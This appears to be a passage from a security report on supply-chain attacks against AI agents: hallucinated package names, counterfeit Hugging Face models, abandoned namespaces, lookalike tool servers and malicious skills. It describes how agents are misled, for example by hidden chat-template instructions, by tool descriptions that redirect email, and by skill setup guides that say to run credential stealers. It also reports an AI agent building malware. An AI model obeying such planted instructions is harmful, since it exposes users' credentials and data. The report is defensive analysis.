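The simplest defence against invented package names is to check that the package exists in the registry. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes a program that does this for coding agents. Agents record the packages a project needs in files such as package.json. YUL intercepts each change to such a file, looks up the packages, and blocks the change if one of them does not exist or if the chosen version is out of date.

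YUL's check runs outside the model, so a misled model cannot skip it. In one trial, the researchers told an agent to add a nonexistent package without looking it up. The agent complied, and YUL blocked the edit. The main experiment, with 60 tasks and 720 runs, measured outdated versions rather than invented names, so it does not show how often YUL stops an invented name in ordinary work.

The experiment did turn up the opposite mistake, in which a model doubted a real release. YUL sometimes recommended a release newer than the model's training data, and in 11 runs DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suspected that the recommendation was an attack. In one run, the model reasoned that the real, current version did not exist, so a model's memory is a poor guide to whether something exists.

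A more basic weakness is that a lookup does not stop an invented name that an attacker has registered, because it finds a package and lets it through. If nobody has registered the name, the installation will fail anyway, though the lookup saves some time and keeps the name out of a file where it might start working if someone registers it later. Spracklen and colleagues made this objection in 2024, and YUL does not overcome it, since it accepts any package that exists and is up to date.

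*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes a system that combines a PyPI lookup with a classifier that judges packages mainly by the number of maintainers and whether the listing links to GitHub. In 385 runs with two small or mid-sized open models, the system flagged 179 package recommendations. About half of the recommended names did not exist. The rest did, so a lookup alone would have accepted them.

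The classifier flagged the packages in the second half only for suspicious metadata, which does not make them malicious, and one appears to be a Mozilla project. Over a third of the prompts were meant to provoke mistakes, so the count is a poor guide to everyday use. Still, the study shows that models recommend doubtful existing packages as well as nonexistent ones.

Finding a package by name therefore does not show that it is the right one, but its creation date can be more informative. If a model recalls a name from training and the package was created after the training data was collected, the model cannot have learned about that package. Either the match is a coincidence or somebody registered the name because models suggest it. An older package can also be malicious, so the agent still needs another reason to trust its source.

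### Changing what the model writes

Other defences try to stop the model from inventing names. One is retrieval, in which a program finds real packages relevant to the task and adds them to the prompt. Djire and colleagues tried it with eight small open models and four programming languages, and it lowered the rate of invented names in only 18 of the 32 combinations. The models did not have to use the suggested packages, which may be why retrieval helped them less than web search helped the coding agents.

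Asking a second model is of limited help if the two models are related. When Raj and Sahu's smaller model kept failing, they passed the request to a larger model of the same family, which produced a clean answer in 14 of 85 cases.

An allowlist, a fixed list of permitted names, gives a firmer guarantee. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) enforces one while the model is writing. A model writes a name in small pieces, and once it starts a package name after an install command, PackMonitor rules out every next piece that cannot lead to a name on the list. In tests with five models, the rate of invented names fell to zero, scores on a coding test did not change, and answers took less than 0.6 seconds longer.

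Zero here means that every name was on the list. If the list is the whole of PyPI, it includes whatever attackers have registered. The method may even add a risk, because a model that starts writing an invented name has to finish with a real one, which could be a lookalike. A shorter, reviewed list would avoid most of this, but somebody would have to keep it up to date, and it would block useful packages that are not on it. PackMonitor also covers only install commands, so it misses names that the model writes directly into a project file.

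Retraining can make models invent package names less often. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) had a model answer coding prompts, checked the package names against PyPI, and trained the model to produce real names more often and invented ones less. They repeated this with reworded prompts so that the model would not just memorise the examples. In a model with seven billion parameters, the rate of invented names on new prompts fell from 21.2% to 2.6%, and coding scores rose slightly. In a larger model, the rate fell from 27.8% to 6.1%, but the average coding score dropped by about four points. An earlier retraining attempt, in the 2024 study, had roughly halved one model's coding score.

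The retrained model needs no lookup each time it answers, which is useful where nobody has installed a checker. But the training relies on PyPI to determine which names are real. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the training will reinforce it without any warning. Churilov's figure of about 1% in six months suggests this would affect few names, though they could include the ones that matter most. The researchers recommend auditing the list of names before training.

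### Holding names at the registry

Registries can prevent people from registering invented names. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names, and npm puts placeholders on names that have hosted malware. Blocking a name protects everyone who uses the registry, including people whose tools do no checks. Since 104 names account for about 42% of the mentions of invented names in Churilov's data, blocking even a short list could remove a large share of the opportunities for attack.

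The other 2,178 names would be harder to cover, because most came from three models or fewer and future models will probably invent different ones. Holding names also keeps them from honest developers who might want them, as defensive registration does. If somebody has already published a harmless package under an invented name, the registry has to judge the uploader's intent, as it would with a copy like loadsh.

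## Counterfeit models and abandoned publisher names

Names on Hugging Face can mislead in three ways, even though nobody else can publish as openai/privacy-filter while OpenAI keeps its account. A new publisher can put a well-known title under a different author name. Somebody can register a company's name before the company does, so the author name looks right. A publisher can also give up a name that other people's software still refers to, which lets a stranger register it.

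Users can sometimes spot a lookalike publisher by comparing author names, but this doesn't help when an account uses the company's exact name. They then have to find out who controls the account. A genuine name can also change hands, so even a careful check that was correct a year ago may now be out of date.

### A fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information in text. The genuine model is at openai/privacy-filter, according to The Hacker News (2026). On May 7, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in another repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) calls this typosquatting, but the repository's name contains no misspelling. The model name is identical to OpenAI's, and the publisher name shares only the word "Open".

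The impostor copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including a link to a genuine OpenAI document. But, as in the Postmark case, only a link from OpenAI's site to the repository would have been evidence that OpenAI published it.

The copied model card differed from the original only in telling users to run a script from the repository. The script printed fake training output to look like an ordinary loader. On Windows it also fetched a program that stole saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets, while on macOS and Linux this step failed without an error message. The script took its instructions from an outside web page, so the attacker could change what it did without editing the repository.

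The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 recorded downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer judged both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two machine-like patterns, which is good evidence that the likes were fake. HiddenLayer published no similar breakdown of the downloads, but more than 13,500 an hour is hard to believe for an unknown publisher.

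The download count is a poor guide to the number of victims. Bots may have made most of the downloads, and the files did harm only if someone ran one of them on Windows. Even if the count was inflated, there may have been victims, because whoever inflated it presumably wanted real people to see the repository, and first place in the trending list would have achieved that. HiddenLayer gives no figure for infected machines, and the number could be a handful or several thousand.

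The fake likes helped the investigators because some of the accounts behind them also followed another publisher, who had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical loader on April 24. The repository titles used the names of DeepSeek, Qwen and other model families. One of the attacker's domains had also served malware connected to a lookalike npm package, so HiddenLayer thinks the campaigns may be linked. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

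### Accounts in a company's name

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a case in which a researcher registered an organisation account on Hugging Face under a company's name. Some of the company's employees found the account, which Hugging Face had not verified, took it for the official one and joined. They then uploaded private models, which the researcher, as the account's owner, could read and replace.

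To demonstrate the danger, the researcher hid a remote-control program in one of the models and uploaded the altered model. It still worked normally, but loading it gave the researcher a way into the victim's systems. Checking who built the model would have been reassuring, because the company's own staff had made the original.

Debian, a volunteer project that makes a widely used version of Linux, encountered the same problem without harm. Kastner (2025), in *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*, asked fellow members whether the "debian" organisation on Hugging Face was theirs. Hugging Face automatically adds users to an organisation if their email address matches its domain. Kastner could not join "debian", and concluded that nobody had linked it to debian.org. After contacting Hugging Face, he set up a temporary organisation called DebianOrg.

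For a while, the real project used a name that looked like an imitation, while somebody else held "debian". Hugging Face then transferred "debian" to the project, and Kastner reported that the system had automatically added another user with a debian.org address. Only people with such an address could use Kastner's test. An outsider, or an agent acting for one, would have needed a verification mark on the account or a link from Debian's own website to confirm that the account was genuine.

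### When a genuine name changes hands

Names can also become misleading long after somebody has checked them. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), published by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how this could happen on Hugging Face. When a user or organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the old name and recreate the models' titles under it. Software that requests a model by author and title normally receives the latest version, so it would download whatever the new owner had uploaded.

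If the old owner deletes the models along with the account, software that uses them stops working. This gives users a reason to investigate, unless somebody takes over the name before they notice the failure.

A transfer is harder to spot, as Saraf and Balassiano illustrate with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model DentalAI/toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images. Another company, Dentalligence, buys DentalAI and moves the model to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to Dentalligence/toothfAIry, so users' software keeps working and they have no reason to update it. DentalAI's administrators then delete the old account, which they no longer need.

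The redirect works only while nothing exists at the old address. If a stranger registers DentalAI and uploads a model called toothfAIry, Hugging Face delivers the stranger's model instead. Users see no error at any point. Dentalligence could have prevented this by keeping the old account open, even if empty, because Hugging Face does not allow two authors to have the same name.

Hugging Face had an ordinary reason to make names available again, because users sometimes misnamed their accounts. In an older forum thread, *Delete organizations / models from the Hub*, some asked staff to delete the accounts, and staff told one user to "feel free to start over". Reusing a name does no harm if nobody else has relied on it, but it is dangerous if the name still appears in other people's code.

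Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on two cloud platforms. Google's Vertex AI lets customers deploy many Hugging Face models in a few steps, and it puts a green check mark on those that Google has verified for deployment. The mark means that a model will run on the platform, not that its publisher is still the same. The researchers found several models that still had the mark even though their publishers' accounts no longer existed on Hugging Face.

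The researchers registered one of the vacant names and uploaded a model under the old title, with code that connected back to their servers. Once Vertex AI had deployed the model, they could access its container, an isolated environment with limited permissions. On Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's counterpart, the same method gave them the permissions of the deployed service and initial access to the user's cloud account. They removed the malicious code after both demonstrations. They do not mention any harm to customers or criminal use of the method.

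Thousands of open-source projects, some of them popular, also referred to models under Hugging Face names that anyone could register. Some of these references were in default settings, where a user might never see them. Kaggle, a data science site owned by Google, offered several such models too. A person can therefore receive a model from a vacant Hugging Face name without ever visiting Hugging Face.

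The researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment. The researchers also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face, but neither their report nor SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* describes a fix by either company.

It is unclear whether people can still register deleted names. In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the risk remained, and Hugging Face does not appear to have announced a change since. GitHub has a partial remedy. According to GitHub's *Renaming an organization*, others can take an organisation's old name, but GitHub permanently retires the combination of owner and repository name if the repository was heavily used, for instance if it was copied more than 100 times in the week before the change.

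Until Hugging Face confirms such a rule, users should assume that someone else can register a vacant name. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning each model to a recorded version, keeping important models in the user's own storage, and searching code for references to vacant names.

### Fake Qwen and Llama models

Some attackers copy only a model's name, without imitating its publisher. The company Pluto Security found 31 malicious Hugging Face repositories disguised as small test versions of Qwen2, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The campaign began in September 2026 and used seven accounts, according to the Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). It targeted people who run models on servers with powerful graphics processors.

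The attack relied on trust_remote_code, a setting that lets a model's publisher supply Python code to run on the user's machine. If the user turned the setting on, the malicious code ran before any model had loaded. Some genuine models also come with custom code, and *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) examines the practice on five model-sharing platforms.

The most popular repository, qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its code installed a cryptocurrency miner on the server and restarted the miner whenever somebody stopped it. The repository had 28,412 downloads by October 28, nearly nine-tenths of the campaign's total of more than 32,000. Pluto Security warns that the download count does not show how many servers were infected.

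The evidence of victims is better here than in the Privacy Filter case. The researchers saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. They estimate that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. That money was mined on someone's servers, but the number of servers can't be worked out from the amount.

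Hugging Face's automatic scans had missed the threat because they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and the harmful part was ordinary Python code. After the accounts were removed, the attacker returned within days with 19 more repositories. When Antipov's report appeared, Hugging Face had blocked the main fake, but a copy under another account was still online.

In November, the security company JFrog found a similar fake, named llama-3.2-1b-tuned after Meta's Llama models. An AI agent seems to have built it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the code, designed to steal passwords and keys, ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the upload, then published what it had stolen, including the agent's access key and database password. JFrog has not identified the person directing the agent.

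Five hours later, the same account returned under a new name with another model, which had no weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Hugging Face displayed no warning about the model, but it disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. Nine of them had only been tests, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The account kept its internal ID number when it changed its name, so a cloud catalogue that recorded these numbers as well as names could probably detect when a stranger had taken over an abandoned name.

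Calling these fakes impersonation takes some care, because "Qwen2" or "Llama" in a title on a model hub often describes what the model was built from, whereas a title on a package registry usually identifies one product. Someone with no connection to Meta may honestly publish a smaller or specially trained version of Llama under a name that includes "Llama". The JFrog fake, with its "tuned" label, imitated this kind of derivative. It falsely claimed to contain such a model, but its name never suggested that Meta had published it, so comparing its author with Meta's account would only have shown that Meta was not the publisher.

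Attackers can also use the names of models that do not exist yet. In *Malicious DeepSeek‑R2 PyTorch Model Discovered Hosting XMRig Miner*, Peles describes a fake DeepSeek-R2 that installed a cryptocurrency miner. It appeared while users were waiting for the successor to DeepSeek-R1. Users had no genuine copy to compare it with, but they could have checked DeepSeek's own account and seen that the company had not released the model there.

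### Five malicious models in 3.27 million

On November 26, 2026, a researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models from two accounts. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported 2,428 downloads by the next day. Düzgün's title calls these downloads "victims", but the text acknowledges that downloads are not the same as people. The count had reached 2,807 by the time Hugging Face disabled the models, according to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*.

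Finding five models among 3.27 million repositories, or about one in 650,000, does not give the rate of malware on the hub. All five were in GGUF, a file format that people often use to run models on their own computers. Only 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files, so the rate for this format was about one in 45,000. Düzgün searched for hidden data in the files and for malicious instructions in their chat templates, the small programs supplied with models that turn a conversation into the exact text the model reads. The result therefore does not cover fakes like those in the Qwen2 campaign, which relied on Python code.

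An account called Mir2k published two of the five models. Their files contained a Windows program for spying on and controlling a computer. The program was stored after the model data, in a part of the file that software for running GGUF models does not read, so loading the model did not start it. Days after the upload, Mir2k changed the chat templates so that the model began every answer with a command that would unpack and start the program if the user ran it. People who had downloaded the models before this change had the hidden program but not the command.

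The other three models came from an account called timdedid and attacked agents. When the user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a fake system instruction, hidden from the user, that told any agent with command access to download and run a script. The attack's success depended on whether the model obeyed and what the agent had permission to do. Düzgün could not retrieve the script, so what it did is unknown.

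It is debatable whether any of the five was impersonation. Both accounts advertised "uncensored" or "abliterated" models, which have been altered to refuse fewer requests. Such models are common on Hugging Face, which hosted more than 6,500 with such labels in July, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Neither account claimed to be Alibaba, though four of the five titles name its Qwen models.

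The Mir2k models also worked as language models. One had a title that suggested it was a GGUF conversion of a Qwen3.5 model modified by a publisher called Huihui. People who convert someone else's model often keep the original title, so if the file was such a conversion, the title was accurate, although it omitted the malware, as the label of any malicious program does. Treating every borrowed title as impersonation would also flag all the honest conversions, raising the same kind of false alarms as a search for similar package names.

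Two details suggest otherwise. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), 12 of the 14 repositories Mir2k had created were empty placeholders named after expected models, which looks like preparation for squatting on the names of future releases. The three models from timdedid were identical copies of one small Qwen3 model, although one had "qwen3.8" in its title. That label misdescribed the contents but made no false claim about the publisher.

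On the evidence, the two Mir2k models were malware with mostly accurate labels, and timdedid's were malware with at least one misleading label. Both sets belong in a count of unsafe models but not in a count of counterfeit publishers. Someone who finds a fake Privacy Filter can get the real one from OpenAI, but the makers of the original models usually do not publish uncensored versions, so anyone who wants one has to decide which third-party publisher to trust.

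KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) advises such users to check who runs the account, how long it has been active and whether they can trace how the file was made. Mir2k's account was new. KIberblick also found a copy of one timdedid model still available from Ollama, another service for downloading models, two days after Düzgün's report. Its hash matched that of the known malicious file, which identified it as dangerous without anyone having to open it. A file with an unfamiliar hash is not necessarily safe, however.

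### What a safe file format prevents

Many older models use pickle, a Python format whose files can run code when opened. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious models in a compressed form of pickle that Hugging Face's scans did not flag. The safetensors format prevents this by storing only the model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged. Its loader also rejects any file that the declared data do not fill exactly, so it would not load a file with a program added at the end, as was done in the Mir2k files. Recent versions of PyTorch, a common library for building models, block code in pickle files by default.

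A format can only protect the file it applies to. A model repository usually contains other files as well, and several of the attacks did not need the weights at all:

| Case | How the malicious code would run | What safetensors weights would change |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Privacy Filter | The user runs a supplied script | Nothing |
| Fake Qwen2 | The user allows the publisher's code | Nothing |
| Fake Llama | Same, or through pickle files | Blocks only the pickle route |
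| Mir2k | The user runs a command that the model prints | Keeps the hidden program out of the weights file |
| timdedid | An agent obeys a hidden instruction | Nothing |

Models in safetensors format also come with chat templates, stored in a separate file, where an attacker can add hidden instructions. In the Mir2k case, the model could still have printed a command, but the program would have had to come from elsewhere.

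Refusing to run the publisher's code is also a sensible precaution, but it works only if the software enforces the refusal. In June 2026, Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026), a model's configuration file could run code on the user's machine even with the trust_remote_code setting switched off, so users who had followed Hugging Face's security advice were also exposed.

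A model's weights can also be harmful even if loading them runs no code. In the MITRE ATLAS case, the researcher used an editing tool to make a Llama 2 model give false answers to factual questions. A safetensors file would store the altered weights like any others, and neither its loader nor a malware scanner would flag them.

ThreatRoundup recommends that people who run community models with agents replace the supplied chat template with a reviewed one. It also advises letting a local agent run commands in a disposable virtual machine rather than on a machine that holds the user's real accounts. These precautions help whether the model is a counterfeit or an honestly labelled model that contains malware.

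## Lookalike tool servers and skills

The malicious models from timdedid could direct an agent only through an instruction hidden in a chat template. A tool server or skill can do this more easily, because an agent routinely reads its description and often follows its instructions. The agent may also give it the credentials for the user's accounts.

### Access to accounts and to the model

In the invoice errand, the agent gives the email server a key to the firm's account and then the invoices. The fake email server of September 2025, postmark-mcp, had the same access. Agents used it to send mail, so it already had every message it copied. A malicious code library can also steal passwords, but it has to find them on the machine where it runs. Agents send keys and data to a fake tool server during ordinary use, even if the server is remote and installs nothing.

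Skills usually run on the user's own machine. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways they differ from ordinary packages. A skill starts with the user's privileges, so an attacker doesn't have to exploit a flaw to gain them, and the attack can consist of plain-language instructions instead of code. According to Unit 42, a malicious skill can also act through accounts where the agent is already logged in. To the company that runs the account, this would look like the user's own agent at work.

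A false server's text can also affect how the agent uses other, genuine servers. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, tested this with four host applications (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline) and up to three models in each. They connected an email tool and a separate calculator whose description falsely stated where emails should go. In most combinations of host and model, the agent sent the user's email to the wrong address without ever calling the calculator. Three of the hosts showed only a short summary by default, so the user would have seen that the email was sent but not where it went.

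Claude Desktop sometimes blocked such calls. The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. Checking that the email server was genuine would not have helped, because the false statement came from a different server. The user has to be able to trust every connected server, including those unrelated to the task.

When two servers offered functions with the same name, Cursor always ran the one from the server listed first in its settings, even if the model had chosen the other. An impostor listed first could therefore send an email even when the model had picked the genuine email server. When Li and Gao reported this, Cursor acknowledged it and classed it as a functional issue.

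Users may not have chosen the false server themselves. In February 2026, Socket described a campaign it called SANDWORM_MODE, in which victims mistook a lookalike npm package for the real one, and the package added a malicious tool server to the settings of their AI coding assistants.

### Product names in server titles

Squatters can take over three different things, and each gets past a different precaution:

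| What the squatter takes | Whom it misleads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A product's name, used as a server's title | People who don't check the publisher | postmark-mcp |
| A publisher's scope | People who read the publisher's name and believe it | Plugins on ClawHub |
| An address that documents mention but nobody owns | People who follow a genuine document | Packages named in companies' own websites |

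Li and Gao looked for openings of the first and third kinds. In late June and early July 2025 they collected 67,057 entries from six registries. Four are indexes, which list servers and link to files kept elsewhere, nearly always on GitHub. The other two, Smithery and npm, store the files themselves. npm does not label tool servers, so the researchers searched for packages with "mcp" in the name and kept those that depended on a known library for building MCP software. Some of the 67,057 entries lead to the same server.

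Li and Gao found 408 groups of npm packages whose names differed only in an added part, such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server" at the end. In 80.6% of the groups, the packages came from different maintainers. They call the corresponding attack affix-squatting. No convention determines which ending a product's maker will use, so a user who knows the product still has to guess the package name. But two honest developers who each wrote a server for the same product would also form such a group, so the figure measures the potential for confusion, not the number of attacks.

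The study's best-known number, 833 vulnerable servers, comes from an automatic check that Li and Gao ran on servers from the four indexes. The check looked for programming flaws that would let somebody misuse a tool, for example by getting it to run their own code. Li and Gao examined 41 of the flagged servers by hand and confirmed 37. The 833 figure doesn't measure impersonation either, because a server with such a flaw may come from exactly the publisher it names, as mcp-remote did, so most of the flagged servers are candidates for repair. The flaws matter here because a false server connected to the same agent could influence what the agent sends to the flawed one.

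The same check flagged 18 servers for suspicious descriptions, which are closer to what an impostor would write. Most were demonstrations of the problem. Five came from developers who had told the model to call other tools, apparently without realising that it might call the wrong one. Li and Gao therefore report no confirmed impostor among the servers they examined, but they were looking for flaws and odd descriptions, so they would have missed a clean copy like the early postmark-mcp.

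For an April study, UpGuard (2026) took 43 brand names, such as GitHub and Tableau, from verified servers in several registries and searched for them among the unverified servers. For every official server, it found between 3 and 15 unverified servers using the same brand name. These lookalikes made up 10–16% of all servers in the registries studied. UpGuard sells products that detect brand impersonation, so it has an interest in finding a large number.

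The count covers names in listings, and UpGuard did not test whether the servers were malicious. Many of the lookalikes are probably honest work by outsiders. A company's own server could also count as a lookalike if it lacked a verification mark, and only 8% of the 847 Smithery servers that UpGuard sampled had one.

UpGuard found nine remote servers for HubSpot, a maker of marketing software. All nine were receiving traffic, although HubSpot ran only one of them. The most used GitHub server on Smithery ran code from an individual's account, not from GitHub, so anyone who took over that account could have reached everyone who used the code. Some users may have had good reasons to prefer these unofficial servers, but popularity was not a reliable sign that a server was official.

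UpGuard also searched 18,000 public settings files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found misspelled server names, along with many more that differed only in capitalisation. It presents these names as proof that users make the mistakes on which typosquatting depends, but they show only that people make typing errors, not that anyone installed anything by mistake. Li and Gao explain that a host starts a local server from a launch command and reaches a remote one at a web address. The settings list the command or address separately from the server's name, so someone who misspelled the name may still have connected to the right server.

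### Official-looking scopes on ClawHub

People who know that titles can be copied will check the publisher instead. This works only if the registry stops others from using the publisher's name.

ClawHub is a registry of skills and plugins for OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that became popular in early 2026. Plugins there can have a scope, as on npm. Underhill (2026), in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*, reports that the company Manifold Security found 23 plugins under the scopes @openclaw and @clawhub that belonged to accounts with no connection to either. All 23 could run code, including one called @openclaw/security-gate.

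ClawHub's documentation said a plugin's scope had to match the account that published it. But the registry had not reserved the official scopes for every package already published, according to Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps*. On npm, only members of an organisation can publish under its scope, and a developer who knew this would have assumed that ClawHub, which used the same notation, enforced the same rule.

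The 23 plugins made up 1.5% of the 1,508 plugins in the catalogue, and about 4% of the 557 that had a scope. Manifold Security read all 23 and found no malicious code, and nobody has reported any harm. The plugins belonged to 15 accounts, according to HEAL Security. Some of the publishers may have thought that the scope showed which agent a plugin was for.

By June 19, ClawHub had unlisted all 23 and set up a process for namespace disputes. If an attacker had found the gap first, a fake plugin would not have needed a misspelled name, and reading the full name carefully would not have protected users. Checking a scope is useful only where the registry enforces it.

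An attacker had already imitated the registry's own name in February. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a malicious skill, published as "clawhub", that posed as the official command-line tool for managing skills. ClawHub removed it within about a day, but a variant was still up when Snyk wrote and had nearly 100 installations. That figure doesn't show how many machines were compromised. OpenClaw's name changes probably made such fakes easier to believe. According to VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026), the project began as Clawdbot and was briefly called Moltbot, so new users could easily have been unsure which spelling was official.

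### Addresses that nobody owned

Both kinds of squatting described so far rely on the user finding the wrong listing. A squatter can also claim an address that a genuine listing or document already points to.

In the four indexes that Li and Gao studied, 1,379 links led to servers that no longer existed. For 212 of them, the GitHub account was gone too, so a stranger could take over its name, as with abandoned publisher names on Hugging Face. Another 304 accounts had changed their names, and links to them worked only because GitHub redirected them. A stranger could end those redirects, as in the DentalAI example.

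In 139 of the redirected cases, somebody had also submitted a server of the same name under the new account. Users would see two entries, one of which depended on the old account name, which anybody could claim.

Together, the two groups make up about 1% of the 52,539 listings in the four indexes. These listings are at risk, but Li and Gao did not register any of the names or report that attackers had. The figure may be somewhat too high because they treated an account name as available if GitHub no longer had a user by that name. GitHub holds the name of a deleted account for 90 days and permanently retires some heavily used repository names.

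A registry could find most of these cases the way Li and Gao did, by testing its links and checking whether the accounts behind them still exist under the same name. Leaked credentials need a different remedy. Among 5,659 configuration examples on the index mcp.so, Li and Gao found nine GitHub access tokens that developers had published by accident, five of them still valid. Someone with a valid token could alter a genuine server at its real address, which is account takeover rather than squatting.

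Companies' own documentation can also point to packages or domains that nobody owns. Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt, which tells AI agents how to use the site. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* that Israeli researchers looked for these files on 6,214 domains of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. On 120 sites, the files named at least one package or domain that nobody had registered.

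The researchers registered a handful of these names and uploaded packages that, when run, only contacted the researchers' server and recorded which programs had started the installation. A machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server within an hour, and a few dozen responses followed. The recorded programs included the coding agents Claude, Codex and Hermes. These responses count installations in which the code ran, whereas the figure of 120 sites counts documents. They are the best evidence in this area that agents will install a squatted package, although few companies were involved and the packages were harmless.

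Such references arise when somebody renames or abandons a package, copies an instruction wrongly or publishes documentation that a model has partly made up, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. The last case involves the same error as slopsquatting, but the error appears on a company's official site, where other agents will trust it.

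The finding also qualifies Postmark's advice to use only packages named in its official documentation. That is still better than searching a registry by name, but it depends on the company owning every name in its documents. Companies can check this with little effort, but once a stranger has registered a forgotten name, an agent that reads the file has no easy way to tell it from a current one.

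Example addresses can cause a similar problem. People who write instructions often make up a domain to stand in for the reader's own, without checking whether anyone owns it. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Manifold Security found such domains in 349 skills and 359,000 files on GitHub. The domains were sending some visitors, apparently Mac users, to scam pages.

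Both numbers count the places where a domain is mentioned, so they don't measure how many people or agents visited one or lost anything. A skill that contains a placeholder may still be genuine and otherwise safe, so the placeholder doesn't make its author an attacker. An author can avoid the problem by using example.com, which the internet's naming authorities have reserved for this purpose so that nobody can register it.

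### The cloned Paperclip skills

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes the largest public case, a July 2026 campaign against users of Paperclip and Browser Use, two popular AI tools. The campaign began with accurate copies. On July 2, somebody created a GitHub organisation called getpaperclipai, imitating the real paperclipai, and copied the whole Paperclip project into it, including its skills.

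By July 5, the copied skills were on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel, and one showed 2,264 installs. The copies were still identical to the originals. On July 11 the attacker added a setup guide with instructions for agents to download and run a program that collected passwords and access keys from the machine. The skills' main files still described legitimate tasks and referred the agent to the guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. A reviewer who read only the main files would have found nothing wrong. This change after publication is an example of drift, which also affects genuine publishers' tools.

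The attacker also uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI. Researchers identified one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills stayed on skills.sh in malicious form for about three weeks and repeatedly appeared on its trending list. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs.

The same attacker wanted the same kind of data in both places, so the contrast suggests a difference in the defences. Researchers have scanned new PyPI packages for malicious code for years. In the skills, the attack was a sentence in a setup guide that looked like an ordinary installation instruction, and the program it pointed to was on an outside server.

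Zenity Labs reports more than 1.7 million installs across the family of skills but warns that this is not a number of users. The number of users may be much smaller, because people may have installed all six skills at once, with each installation raising all six counters. On July 11, the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and the six together showed 46,600, almost exactly six times as many, so the six counters must have been nearly equal. By August, individual skills showed close to 300,000 installs, again about a sixth of the total. The collection may therefore have been installed about 300,000 times.

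Even 2,264 installations in three days would not mean 2,264 victims. That total is high for an unknown publisher, so some installations may have been automated or repeated. An agent that had installed the skills also had to open the setup guide and follow it before anything happened. Zenity Labs observed credential theft in its own test environment, but it does not know how many people the attacker stole from.

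Download and install counts for skills are hard to interpret, even in a controlled test. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a harmless fake skill reached 26,000 agents in June 2026, but the number comes from AIR, the security firm that made the skill.

The Paperclip campaign was probably not isolated. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs also found dozens of other skills that behaved dangerously, and hundreds of empty packages that seemed to reserve names for later attacks.

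### How many malicious skills are impostors

Nobody has measured how often malicious tool servers impersonate someone. For skills there are several counts, and they give very different impressions.

Liu and colleagues made the most careful count of malicious skills. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two registries that index public GitHub projects. A scan for suspicious code and instructions left 4,287 candidates. The researchers ran these in isolated containers with fake passwords as bait, recorded what the skills did, and manually reviewed the ones that behaved suspiciously. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the total. A single actor had published about 85 of these (54.1%) by filling in a template with one brand name after another.

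More than half of the confirmed malicious skills were therefore impersonations. But if we count attackers instead of skills, this figure is evidence about only one person or group. Without that actor, only 72 malicious skills would remain. The records of package confusion had the same weakness.

The count of 157 is probably too low. The researchers stopped each run after 60 seconds, so they could have missed skills that waited longer to act. They could also have missed skills that were not yet malicious. The Paperclip copies, for example, would have counted as harmless until July 11.

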